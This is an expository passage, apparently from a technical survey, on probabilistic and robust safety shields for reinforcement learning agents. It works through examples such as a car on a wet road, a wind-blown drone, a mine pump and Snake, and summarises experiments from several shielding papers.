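The shield needs a horizon because an event with the same small probability at every step will eventually happen. If the drone flies forever, its motors will fail at some point, so a shield without a horizon would be almost as strict as a worst-case one. Engineers can set the horizon $h$ to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes.

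Let $x_h(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from $s$ within $h$ steps. It is 1 if $s$ is itself unsafe. For all other states $x_0(s) = 0$, and for $h \ge 1$

$$q_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x_{h-1}(s'), \qquad x_h(s) = \min_a q_h(s,a).$$

The shield permits $a$ in $s$ if $q_h(s,a) \le \varepsilon$. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

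Suppose the car on the wet road slides one cell further than intended in 5 per cent of the steps in which it moves. It has speed 2 and seven free cells ahead, and the agent proposes to accelerate to speed 3. Accelerating would move the car three cells, or four if it slides, and the safest action after that would be to brake.

If four free cells are left, the car hits the van only if it slides in both of the next two steps, which has a probability of $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. If three are left, one slide in either step is enough, and the probability is $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0975$. The risk of accelerating is therefore

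$$0.95 \times 0.0025 + 0.05 \times 0.0975 = 0.00725,$$

or about 0.7 per cent. The worst-case shield required nine free cells for this manoeuvre. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 per cent, seven are enough:

| Free cells before accelerating | Computed risk, $h = 2$ | Computed risk, $h = 3$ or more | Worst-case shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.25% | 14.3% | forbids |
| 7 | 0 | 0.7% | forbids |
| 8 | 0 | 0.01% | forbids |
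| 9 | 0 | 0 | permits |

The second column shows what happens if the horizon is too short. With six free cells, most of the danger lies in the third step, so a shield with a two-step horizon computes a risk of only 0.25 per cent and lets the car accelerate. One step later, every available action has a risk of nearly 10 per cent or more. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, warn of this problem and recommend a horizon longer than the distance between any two neighbouring decision points.

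A probabilistic shield also needs a rule for states in which no action meets the threshold. It can trigger a fixed response, such as braking or landing, or permit only the safest action available. Könighofer and colleagues generally avoid the problem with a relative threshold, which compares each action with the safest one, so at least one action is always permitted. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives an example with a factor of one half, in which the safest behaviour leads to harm with a probability of 10 per cent and the shield permits any action with a risk of up to 20 per cent. However, if the safest action has no risk, the shield permits only actions with no risk. With seven free cells the car could brake without risk, so a relative threshold would forbid it to accelerate, as the worst-case shield does.

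### A drone in the wind

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment on how much the choice of $\varepsilon$ matters. A drone must deliver a package in a grid world without hitting a building. Each cell has its own wind direction, and the wind pushes the drone that way with a probability of 5 per cent. The researchers used pre-shields with a horizon of 20 steps and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05, and trained another agent without a shield.

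The unshielded agent learned to take the shortest route, through a narrow gap between the buildings, where the risk of a crash was relatively high. With shield thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, the drone still flew through the gap but kept slightly further from the buildings. With a threshold of 0, it flew all the way round and earned a lower reward. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training. The two shields that tolerated some risk led to faster learning and a higher reward than the strictest shield or no shield.

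The unshielded agent could have flown any of these routes, so its lower reward must come from how it learned. Crashes reduced its reward, and it had to search through routes that the shields ruled out. The strictest shield, by contrast, ruled out a good route. The experiment used one grid and one wind strength, and the best threshold could be quite different elsewhere. Neither the experiment nor the shield's definition shows that a threshold of 0.03 keeps crashes below 3 per cent of flights.

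### Why a limit on each step does not limit the whole run

Suppose an agent takes four steps, and at each one it can choose between a safe action and a risky one that causes an accident with a probability of 8 per cent. The limit is 10 per cent within four steps. At the first step, the shield permits the risky action, because the agent could act safely afterwards and the total would be 8 per cent. If nothing happens, the agent is in the same position at the second step, and the shield permits the risky action again. An agent that takes it every time has an accident with probability

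$$1 - 0.92^4 \approx 0.28.$$

The figure would be 81 per cent over 20 steps. Each permission is correct if the agent is careful later, but nothing makes it so. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the usual shield ignores past risk to keep the computation tractable, so the agent can still reach states where the guarantee no longer holds.

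*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* discusses a similar example and defends this design, arguing that a shield that tracks past risks tends to be conservative and hard to compute, and restricts the agent because of dangers it has already survived. The argument has some merit, because after a lucky first step the future looks the same as it did before, and a rule about the future alone should give the same answer. But if an operator has promised that at most one delivery in ten will end in an accident, that limit applies to whole runs, and a shield that considers only future risk doesn't guarantee it.

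In one test in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026), a power-management task had a limit of 1 per cent on the probability of ever reaching a bad state. An agent that ignored safety reached one with a probability of 47.9 per cent. A shield that limited only the risk added by each choice never blocked anything, so the probability remained 47.9 per cent.

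The simplest remedy is to lower the limit per step. In the four-step case, a limit of 2.5 per cent per step would keep the total below 10 per cent, but it would forbid taking the risky action even once, which the 10 per cent limit allows.

### What one run reveals about a policy

A shield that takes the past into account can do better, but it is still imperfect. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are tasks in which no shield can both keep every agent within the limit and leave every safe agent alone, whereas worst-case shields achieve both for worst-case safety.

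The proof uses a simple example in which chance sends the agent left or right with equal probability. Each branch offers a safe action and an action that certainly ends in an accident, and the probability of an accident over the whole run must not exceed 50 per cent. A policy that chooses the accident on only one branch is within this limit, but a policy that chooses it on both is not. When the agent chooses the accident on the left, the shield has no information about what it would have done on the right. If the shield blocks the action, it may be interfering with a policy that is within the limit. If it permits the action, it must block the accident on the right, and it then interferes with the policy that chooses the accident only there.

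Any shield of this kind therefore has to assume something about the branches the agent did not take. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on them. It keeps a running tally of the risk taken so far,

$$\sum_k \Pr(k)\,\big[q(s_k, d_k) - x(s_k)\big],$$

where $\Pr(k)$ is the probability of reaching decision $k$ along this path and $d_k$ is the agent's choice there, which may be random. The quantities $q$ and $x$ are the same as before, but without a horizon. The bracket is the extra risk compared with the safest choice. Once a choice would push the tally above the limit minus $x(s_0)$, the risk that was unavoidable from the start, the shield permits only the safest actions.

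This shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it doesn't always keep the total within the limit. At the fork, the accident on either side adds $0.5 \times 1$ to the total, which is just within the limit, so the shield permits both. The pessimistic shield assumes instead that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible elsewhere. It keeps every agent within the limit, but it permits risks only after the agent has been careful for long enough.

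Applied to the four-step case, with an agent that proposes the risky action every time, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Risky actions permitted | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% limit, checked at each step | all four | 28% |
| 2.5% limit, checked at each step | none | 0 |
| Optimistic tally | the first | 8% |
| Pessimistic tally | the last | 8% |

The optimistic tally stays within the limit here because a run can only continue or end in an accident, so there are no other branches to misjudge. In Heck and colleagues' benchmarks, the pessimistic shield was about as strict as a worst-case shield, and the optimistic one had no advantage over a limit on each step.

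They therefore also build shields from recorded decisions. The program starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then goes through the records one by one. It adds a decision to the permitted ones if even the most dangerous policy that the enlarged shield would allow stays within the limit. At the fork, the accident on the left might come first in the records, and the program would then permit it and permanently refuse the one on the right. An unhelpful decision early in the records can therefore use up allowed risk that a better one needs later.

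The program can also collect the records while the agent is running, but it may update the shield only between episodes. If it updated the shield at every step, the shield would allow the accident on whichever side the agent went, left or right, so the agent would have an accident either way.

In the power-management task, the shield built from records reduced the risk from 47.9 to 1.0 per cent and permitted 79 per cent of the agent's choices, compared with 77 per cent for a worst-case shield. The difference between the shields was much larger in a drone-delivery task with 87,000 states and a risk limit of 20 per cent. Without a shield, a reckless agent crashed with a probability of 91 per cent. The worst-case shield permitted 16 per cent of its choices, while the shield built from records permitted 74 per cent and reached the 20 per cent risk limit. The shield with a limit on each step did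 better still, permitting 92 per cent of choices with a risk of 13.9 per cent, but this was luck, since the same kind of shield had failed completely in the power-management task.

### Putting the risk budget into the state

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, get around the problem of the fork by making the agent say in advance how it will divide its risk. They add a number $q$ to each state, the safety level, which is the greatest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state that the agent may still incur. It starts at the limit $p$ for the whole run. At each step, the agent chooses a probability $\pi(a)$ for each action and also a safety level $\alpha(s')$ for each state that may come next. The shield accepts only choices for which

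$$\sum_a \pi(a) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \alpha(s') \le q \qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha(s') \ge \beta(s') \text{ for every } s'.$$

The first condition prevents the agent from allocating more risk than it has. In the second, $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk from $s'$, so the agent can't assign $s'$ a risk that is too low to achieve. For an unsafe state, $\beta$ is 1.

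In the four-step case, the agent starts with $q = 0.10$. The risky action has a 0.08 probability of an accident, so the level $q'$ after an outcome without one must satisfy $0.08 + 0.92\,q' \le 0.10$, which gives at most 0.022. This is too low for the agent to take a second risky action with certainty, but it may take one at random with a probability of 27 per cent, which brings the total probability of an accident to 10 per cent. At the fork, the agent must divide a level of 0.5 before it learns which way it will go. For example, it can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, and if it then goes right, the shield blocks the accident. This is consistent with the impossibility proof, which concerns shields that receive only the agent's past and present choices.

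The method requires a finite MDP and known safety dynamics (the transition probabilities of everything that matters for safety), but the rewards may be unknown. Under these assumptions, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that chooses actions based on the extended state $(s,q)$ reaches an unsafe state with probability at most $p$, over a run of any length. They show by induction that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $n$ steps is at most $q$. For a safe state and $n = 0$, the probability is zero. If the claim holds for $n$ steps, then the probability for $n+1$ steps is at most the average of the next safety levels, which the first condition keeps at or below $q$. As with a worst-case shield, the guarantee holds even for an untrained network.

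They prove in their second theorem that if $\beta$ is exact, the best policy under the shield earns as much reward as the best of all policies that respect the limit, including those that use the full history. If $\beta$ is only an approximation, the reward approaches this optimum as the approximation improves, provided some policy stays strictly below the limit.

The approximation must not underestimate the risk. The usual algorithm, value iteration, starts from a risk of zero and works upwards, so its estimate is too low if it stops early. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use interval iteration, which also computes an upper bound. In every state, at least one action must lead to successors whose average bound is no higher than the state's own. Otherwise, the agent could have no acceptable action.

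They trained PPO under this shield in small grid worlds, a data-streaming task and a version of Pacman, with limits between 0.1 and 5 per cent. The Pacman task had more than 100,000 states even after they left the coins out of the safety model. The shielded agents stayed within the limit throughout training, and in the grid worlds they earned nearly the maximum reward. They learned slightly more slowly than plain PPO in most tasks and much more slowly in two where the direct route runs through lava. PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimization, another method that works with a cost budget, learned to respect the limit but earned less. When the limit was relaxed to 50 per cent, constrained policy optimization found the best policy in two simple tasks but took much longer, while PPO-Lagrangian failed in both.

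This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the shield had an exact model of the dangers while the other methods had to discover them. *ProSh* (2025) uses a risk budget without a model, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned risk estimate.

### Limits on the risk of being at risk

A single limit on the probability of an accident treats all routes to that accident alike. An operator may also want to keep the agent out of situations in which an accident has become likely, even if it then escapes, because a human would have to take over. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2026), in *SC2*, handle requirements such as

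$$P_{\ge 0.9}\big(G\; P_{\ge 0.6}(G\, \neg\text{unsafe})\big).$$

The inner part is true in a state if the agent, continuing with its policy, has at least a 60 per cent chance of avoiding unsafe states forever. The whole formula requires at least a 90 per cent chance that the agent never enters a state where the inner part is false.

The formula belongs to CPCTL, a restricted form of probabilistic computation tree logic, which extends temporal logic with statements about probabilities. CPCTL allows propositions and their negations, "and", limits of the form $P_{\ge q}$ nested to any depth, and a version of "until" that can also express G. It does not allow "or" between such statements. Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025) introduced CPCTL and proved the theorem that SC2's safety guarantee depends on.

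SC2 extends the idea of the safety level by adding to the state a probability for each temporal part of the formula and a truth value for each statement about the current state. The example has two probabilities, one for avoiding unsafe states forever and one for always staying in states with good prospects. At each step the agent chooses the next values of both, and neither average may fall below its current value. If the first probability drops below 0.6, the second becomes zero.

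The method again assumes a finite environment and a known model. Before training, an algorithm computes which combinations of values are achievable in each state. The raw output of a neural network will often break the conditions, so the program mixes it with a choice known to be acceptable until the result satisfies them. The 2026 paper proves that the final policy satisfies the formula and that no other policy satisfying it earns more reward. It also proves that the formula holds during training, when PPO picks its choices at random and in effect follows a mixture of many policies.

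The optimality theorem concerns the best policy under the shield, which PPO may not find. The experiments covered data streaming, a grid world with bombs and two sizes of Pacman, with three to five training runs each. They compared an outer limit of 0.9 with one of 0.5, but included no other learning method. They show that the computation is feasible for more than 100,000 states, but not how much reward the agent loses through the extra layer of caution compared with a simple limit on accidents.

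### Computing the shield while the agent runs

All of these shields require the risk of every action in every state, and computing these risks in advance can take too long. Könighofer and colleagues instead compute the shield during operation, and only for states that the agent is about to reach. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020), which introduced the method, gives the example of a service robot in a factory. While the robot travels along a corridor, it has no decisions to make, so the program uses this time to compute the risks of the actions available at the other end.

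The program builds a small MDP that covers only the near future. The other vehicles keep moving while the robot drives down the corridor, so the MDP includes every position they may have reached by the time it arrives, with probabilities from a given model of their behaviour. For each of these positions, the program computes the lowest achievable risk of each action over the following $h$ steps. If another vehicle makes a decision in the meantime, that choice is no longer uncertain, and the program can update the result.

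Könighofer and colleagues tested this on a two-player version of the game Snake, in which each snake must eat its own apples without running into itself or the other snake. The agent decides only at crossings. Computation time grows exponentially with the horizon. Every computation took less than a second for horizons up to 17 steps. At 20 steps the average was still below one second, but the slowest took about three, and near 30 steps the average was more than ten seconds. For comparison, they cite an earlier study of a similar game, where computing a complete shield in advance took about six hours for a horizon of only 10 steps.

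The method has no upper limit on computing time, so the agent must be able to wait if it reaches a decision before the computation finishes. A factory robot can wait at the end of a corridor, but a car can't stop and wait on a motorway. The method is also of little use if the agent has to decide at every step, because this leaves no time between decisions and makes the model of the near future very large.

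In the Snake experiments, a simple Q-learning agent won 96 of 100 games with the shield and 54 without it. Könighofer and colleagues also trained deep Q-networks to play aggressively by cutting off the other snake. Some of these agents had an "informed shield", which gave them a penalty of 100 for every action it blocked. The table shows how many of 1,000 games the trained agents won. In the games played with a shield, it blocked every action with a risk above 1 per cent unless no safer one was available.

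| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, 1% threshold | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, 1% threshold | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, 50% threshold | 741 | 925 |

With the shield, the four agents performed about equally well, and none lost a game through a collision. Without it, the agent that had trained unprotected was clearly the best. The penalties helped, but they did not replace experiencing actual collisions. Könighofer and colleagues suspect this is because the shield penalises actions that could lead to a collision several steps later, which makes the connection harder to learn.

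## Shields when the environment model is unknown or wrong

A shield needs a model of the environment, and for many tasks nobody has one. The agent must then gather data for the model by acting in the environment without a shield. For example, measuring how often a car slides on an icy road requires driving on ice. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that collecting all the data before computing the shield doesn't solve this problem, because the agent is unprotected during data collection.

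Researchers have found several ways to reduce the problem, but in each one, either someone supplies part of the missing knowledge in advance or the agent has some accidents.

### Inferring an automaton from past runs

Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) start without a model of the environment in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*. The user supplies a safety specification and a way to sort observations into a finite number of labels. While the agent trains, a program infers an automaton from the agent's recorded runs and regularly computes a new shield from that automaton.

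The program uses a variant of RPNI, an older algorithm for learning automata from examples. It first arranges all the runs in a tree where each state represents one history of actions. It then merges states as long as the resulting automaton still reproduces every recorded observation. Merging lets the shield block actions the agent has never tried. Suppose a robot takes two steps forward from its starting point and falls into a pit. In other runs it first waits for one time step, and its observations afterward match those it makes without waiting. The algorithm merges the two situations and predicts that waiting and then taking two steps forward also ends in the pit.

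Early in training, the original algorithm has little data to contradict a merge, so it merges too many states and the shield blocks harmless actions. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two states only if the same long sequence of actions and observations has followed both. They also treat untried actions as safe unless a merge suggests otherwise. As a result, the shield usually can't prevent a mistake until the agent has made it or a similar one.

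The usual safety proof applies once the automaton covers everything the real system can do. It reaches that coverage only in the limit, and only if the agent eventually tries every action the shield permits and the episodes are long enough to reach every state. The method also assumes that the agent's action and an observable move by the environment together determine what happens next. The researchers removed all other randomness from their test tasks.

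Waga and colleagues trained 30 agents per method on each of seven tasks, and the shielded agents had the fewest episodes with violations on every task. In a car-racing game, the number fell by 77 per cent, from an average of 180 without a shield. In a grid world with a second, randomly moving robot, it fell only from 6,996 to 5,623. The final shielded policies in the grid world completed 73 per cent of test episodes without a violation, compared with 80 per cent for policies trained without a shield. Waga and colleagues suspect that the merging had ruled out some useful exploration. Computing the shields added as much as two and a half hours to training.

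### Estimating unknown probabilities

Engineers often know which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. For example, they may know that a car can slide one cell too far on a wet road, but not the probability that it will. With the adaptive shield, the user supplies the states and the possible transitions between them, and the program estimates the probabilities by counting how often each transition occurs during training. It stores each estimate as an interval, which narrows as the program collects more data. A robust shield assumes the most dangerous probabilities within these intervals, and an optimistic shield assumes the least dangerous.

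The wet-road example shows the difference. The car has speed 2 and seven free cells ahead, and the shield permits a risk of at most 1 per cent. If the car slides with probability $p$ whenever it moves, accelerating to speed 3 and then braking leads to a collision with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$. Suppose the car has slid in exactly 5 per cent of the steps observed so far. With a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for $p$, the two shields compute these risks:

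| Observed steps | Interval for $p$ | Risk, optimistic shield | Risk, robust shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6–11.3% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.7–6.5% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 4.6–5.4% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

If $p$ is 5 per cent, the risk is 0.7 per cent and accelerating is acceptable. The robust shield still forbids accelerating after 1,000 steps. The optimistic shield permits it after 100 steps, but would also permit it if $p$ were 11 per cent and the risk were more than three times the limit.

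In the experiments, the program updated the estimates and the shield every 1,000 episodes. The robust shield starts with no data, so almost every action looks too dangerous, and it falls back on the actions that look least dangerous. It can stay this strict even as data come in, because it treats an action with too little data like one known to be dangerous. If it blocks the action, the agent never tries it, and the interval stays wide.

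The researchers therefore let the agent ignore the shield whenever it explored at random, which it did in 5 per cent of its steps. When they restricted exploration to actions the shield permitted, agents in two of the five test environments missed better routes. The method gives up strict protection during training to learn a better model.

One of these environments rewards the agent for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it. The table shows averages over 100 training runs:

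| Shield | Reward of the final policy | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4 | 99.2% |
| Adaptive, robust | 8.3 | 3.9% |
| Computed from the true probabilities | 19.9 | 4.5% |

The agent was about as safe with the adaptive shield as with a shield that used a perfect model, but it collected less than half as much reward. In most of the environments, the two shields also allowed similar numbers of violations during training.

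A robust shield does not always lead to the safest policy. In an aircraft task, the agent must keep its distance from another plane that changes altitude at random. The agent soon found an imperfect route and used it often, so the intervals along that route became narrow. Other routes looked riskier only because the agent had rarely tried them, so the shield kept it on the first one. More frequent updates did not reliably help. In a task where the agent has to walk around a predator, updating every 250 episodes instead of every 1,500 raised the share of unsafe episodes from 3.7 to 9.7 per cent. In the gravity task, the same change lowered the share from 3.5 per cent to zero, but the reward fell from 11.0 to −2.3.

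These results have no statistical guarantee, because the default method for updating the intervals does not provide one. The researchers also tested intervals with a guarantee, but these need more data and sometimes remained too wide to be useful.

### One shield for every model that fits the data

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, obtain a guarantee by collecting data before the agent starts training. Their program samples every action in every state of the abstraction and computes a confidence interval for each transition probability. The intervals define a set of possible models, and the shield must be safe for all of them.

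It uses the risk budget described in the previous section, where the agent allocates a safety level $\alpha(s')$ to each possible next state. The only change is that the allocation must now be affordable under the worst probabilities in the set. With $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ for the set of distributions consistent with the data and $q$ for the current budget, the condition is

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, \alpha(s') \le q.$$

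If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every policy the shield accepts stays within the limit on the real task, even at the start of training. The target is 95 per cent confidence that all the intervals are correct at once. The program divides the remaining 5 per cent among all the transitions, so each interval must be wider than in the wet-road table. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, the best reward available under the shield approaches the best reward of any safe policy as the data accumulate.

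Data alone cannot show that a transition is impossible. A car that has never skidded in 10,000 trials may still skid once in a million. The user therefore has to supply either the list of possible transitions or a minimum probability for any transition that exists. If this minimum is 1 per cent, and the observed outcomes provably account for more than 99 per cent of the probability, no other outcome is possible.

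The researchers tested the method on two versions each of a data-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples of each action in each state. The robust shields met the required safety level throughout. A shield that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities often led to higher rewards, but frequently missed the required level when there were few samples. With very little data, the robust method could not produce a shield for the version of Pacman in which moves sometimes fail, because no behaviour was safe under every possible model. As the number of samples grew, the robust shields' rewards approached those of a shield with the true model. Each measurement used only 15 test episodes, too few to check the strictest limit of 1 per cent, so the evidence for safety at that limit is mainly the proof.

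Sampling every action in every state requires a simulator in which accidents do no harm. It also takes a lot of data. Pacman's abstraction has 4,624 states, so taking 20,000 samples in each state requires more than 90 million samples per action. If the simulator's probabilities differ from the real ones, the guarantee holds only in the simulator.

### Repairing a broken assumption

Better probability estimates don't help when something happens that the model rules out. As explained earlier, a classical shield then permits every action. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) propose a shield that instead detects the broken assumption and rewrites the specification while the system is running.

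They write specifications in GR(1), a fragment of linear temporal logic that separates assumptions about the environment from guarantees the agent must provide. Computing a shield from a GR(1) specification takes only polynomial time. Their main example is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding but could ignite methane. The guarantees are

$$G(\text{highwater} \rightarrow X\,\text{pump}) \quad\text{and}\quad G(\text{methane} \rightarrow X\,\neg\text{pump}).$$

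If the water is high while methane is present, the pump would have to be both on and off at the next step. The specification therefore assumes that high water and methane never occur together: $G(\neg\text{highwater} \lor \neg\text{methane})$. It also assumes that two consecutive steps of pumping bring the water down.

Suppose methane now appears while the water is high. The repair takes the following steps:

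1. A monitor compares the latest observations with the assumptions, detects the contradiction and pauses the agent.
2. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened. Here it can simply drop the assumption that high water and methane never coincide.
3. A synthesis program checks whether the agent can still provide both guarantees. In this case it can't, and the program returns a strategy by which the environment could force a violation.
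4. The learning program uses this strategy to find a weaker guarantee that the agent can provide. The pump now has to run after high water only if there is no methane: $G(\text{highwater} \land \neg\text{methane} \rightarrow X\,\text{pump})$.
5. The synthesis program computes a new shield, and the agent continues.

In the fourth step, Georgescu and colleagues choose to give up the flooding rule because they consider an explosion worse. Logic alone does not determine which guarantee to weaken, and the program could equally have allowed pumping when methane is present. A real system would need such priorities in advance.

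They prove that the repaired specification is consistent with what happened, that the agent can satisfy it, and that neither its assumptions nor its guarantees are stricter than before. The agent therefore always has a permitted action after a repair, but the program can achieve this by giving up a safety rule. In the mine, the repaired specification allows the water to keep rising for as long as there is methane.

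In the experiment, high water and methane never coincided during training but could afterwards. The table shows averages over ten training runs for the learning agents. An episode counts as compliant if it never breaks the repaired rules.

| Controller | Reward after training | Compliant episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network, no shield | −672 | 0% |
| Deep Q-network, original shield | −747 | 0% |
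| Deep Q-network, adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |
| Fixed controller for the repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |

The original shield allowed any action when its two rules conflicted. Fixing this reduced reward only slightly, and the learning agent did much better than the fixed controller, which follows the same rules but does not use electricity prices.

The second test used a modified version of the submarine game Seaquest, in which oxygen falls by one unit per step. After training, the rate doubled to two units per step once the oxygen level reached 48 out of 64. With the original shield, the submarine ran out of oxygen in every test episode. With the adaptive shield, it never ran out, though the reward fell from 225 in training to 59, partly because the faster loss of oxygen makes the game harder. The change came while the submarine still had plenty of oxygen. If it had come when the submarine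 was already too deep to surface in time, no repair to the shield could have saved the submarine.

### Why progress is harder to enforce than safety

Georgescu and colleagues also wanted high water in the mine to clear eventually every time it occurs, which is a liveness property rather than a safety property. The original assumptions make this impossible to guarantee, because methane could be present forever and the pump could then never run. The researchers had to add the assumption that the mine is free of methane for two consecutive steps infinitely often.

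Nobody can ever observe a violation of this assumption, because methane that has been present for a thousand steps may still clear at the next one. The monitor can warn the engineers after a long wait, but there is no clear moment to start a repair.

The same difficulty affects the agent's own goals. Suppose a car must eventually reach its destination. Waiting one more step does not make the destination unreachable, so a shield that checks one action at a time will not forbid waiting, and the car may wait forever. A shield can prevent the car from entering a dead end from which it could never reach the destination. Georgescu and colleagues' shield keeps the goal achievable in this way, but it does not force the agent to pursue the goal and relies on the rewards for that.

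### Looking ahead in a learned world model

The methods so far use finite lists of states, which nobody can write down for camera images. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) instead uses a world model, a neural network that learns to predict how the environment will change. The network, DreamerV3, compresses each image into a short internal description and predicts how the agent's action will change that description. A program can then simulate possible futures without generating images.

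Before each action, the program simulates many futures from the current situation, using the agent's present policy. If a large enough share of them stays safe for $n$ steps, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise, a backup policy trained only to avoid violations takes over. Prediction errors accumulate over long simulations, so additional networks, called safety critics, estimate the danger beyond the last simulated step. The program then uses the new experience in the next round of training the world model.

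Two kinds of error can make the computed risk wrong. One comes from simulating only a limited number of futures, and Goodall and Belardinelli give a bound for it. With a perfect model, the estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true probability, with confidence $1-\delta$, if the number of simulated futures is at least

$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2} \ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

For an error of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, 185 futures are enough. With a learned model, 738 are enough, which is still manageable.

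The other error comes from the model itself and is much harder to control. The theorem for learned models requires the predicted probabilities for the next state to differ from the true ones by at most $\epsilon/n$ in every state, measured by total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event). For $n = 15$ steps and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is less than 0.7 percentage points. Goodall and Belardinelli also calculate how much data would guarantee this accuracy in a small environment where a program can count transitions. With 100 states and four actions, their formula gives about two billion trials of each relevant action in each state. The bound is very cautious, and far less data would probably be enough in practice, but no comparable bound exists for a neural network that predicts images.

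They suggest that the model may only need to be accurate in states that matter for safety. But a well-shielded agent rarely visits the most dangerous of these states, so the model has the least data where accuracy matters most. Heck and colleagues likewise write that shields based on learned models can be provably safe only if the model's accuracy is formally guaranteed.

In a small set of Atari games, Goodall and Belardinelli's agents committed significantly fewer violations during training than agents trained with other safety methods, and in some games also scored much higher. The method therefore reduces accidents, even though the conditions of its theorem are practically impossible to check.

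The later *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a backup policy to be as safe as possible and lets the agent act freely only while the backup could still rescue it. The risk limit for an episode is divided among its steps, so a limit of 5 per cent over 500 steps, for example, allows a risk of 0.01 per cent per step. If the transition probabilities are known, the guarantee holds from the start of training. A second version estimates these probabilities, a third learns the risk directly, and a fourth uses DreamerV3, where the guarantee again depends on an accurate model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) also learns the risk directly, but for sequences of actions instead of single steps, and reports considerably safer training on navigation tasks.

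A world model replaces the hand-written transition model, but not the safety labels. Goodall and Belardinelli's agent receives an image at each step together with a list of the propositions that are true, such as "red light" or "collision". The program needs this list to evaluate a rule like

$$\neg\text{collision} \land (\text{red light} \rightarrow \text{stop}).$$

The 2023 paper assumes that an expert has labelled the states, and *RECREG* also takes the labelling function as given. Goodall and Belardinelli consider this more realistic than assuming known dynamics. But someone still has to label what the camera records, and the networks need examples of collisions to learn which situations lead to them.

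### The cost of writing a model

Engineers who understand the environment can avoid most of these problems by writing the model themselves. Pranger and Könighofer explain why few do. Their synthesis program, Tempest, requires a model in PRISM, a specialised language for probabilistic systems that most reinforcement-learning researchers have never used. Engineers also have to decide which details matter for safety. Until recently, users then had to run Tempest from the command line, extract the shield from its output and write their own code to connect it to the agent.

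The Python library TempestPy removes the last of these obstacles. The user provides a model file, a safety property (such as the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps), and a risk threshold. The library computes the shield once and connects it to a standard learning algorithm.

Minigrid Safe removes the modelling work as well, but only for grid worlds. It extends Minigrid, a popular collection of grid worlds, with slippery tiles, controls that sometimes repeat an action, and other moving characters. One command turns an environment into a readable PRISM model. Because the environment and the model come from the same definition, they match automatically, and the user doesn't have to write a function that translates observations into model states. The generated model treats any other characters as opponents.

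Pranger and Könighofer trained agents in two of these worlds, with five runs per setting. In the first, the agent had to cross slippery ground next to lava. Shielded agents with risk thresholds of 1 and 0.1 per cent earned high rewards early and rarely slipped into the lava, while an unshielded agent eventually earned reasonable rewards but kept having accidents. In the second, an opponent patrolled the grid. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid being caught.

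Both experiments used an exactly correct model, so they don't show how well a shield works when the model is wrong. No program defines the world in which a robot or car operates, so an engineer still has to write a model and compare it with reality. Pranger and Könighofer plan automatic translation for other simulators, including the robotics simulator Isaac Lab. Users would then not have to write PRISM code, but the shield could be only as accurate as the simulator.

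## Shields that use uncertain readings of the scene

In most of the experiments described so far, the simulator gave the shield the facts it needed about the current state. Outside a simulator, these facts come from a detector, which sometimes makes mistakes. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, object that earlier methods treated such facts as noise-free. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, note that a shield's guarantees depend on assumptions about perception.

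### Missed hazards and false alarms

A shield allows a harmful action when the detector misses a hazard and blocks a useful one when the detector raises a false alarm. Most detectors compute a score and report a hazard when the score exceeds a threshold, so lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

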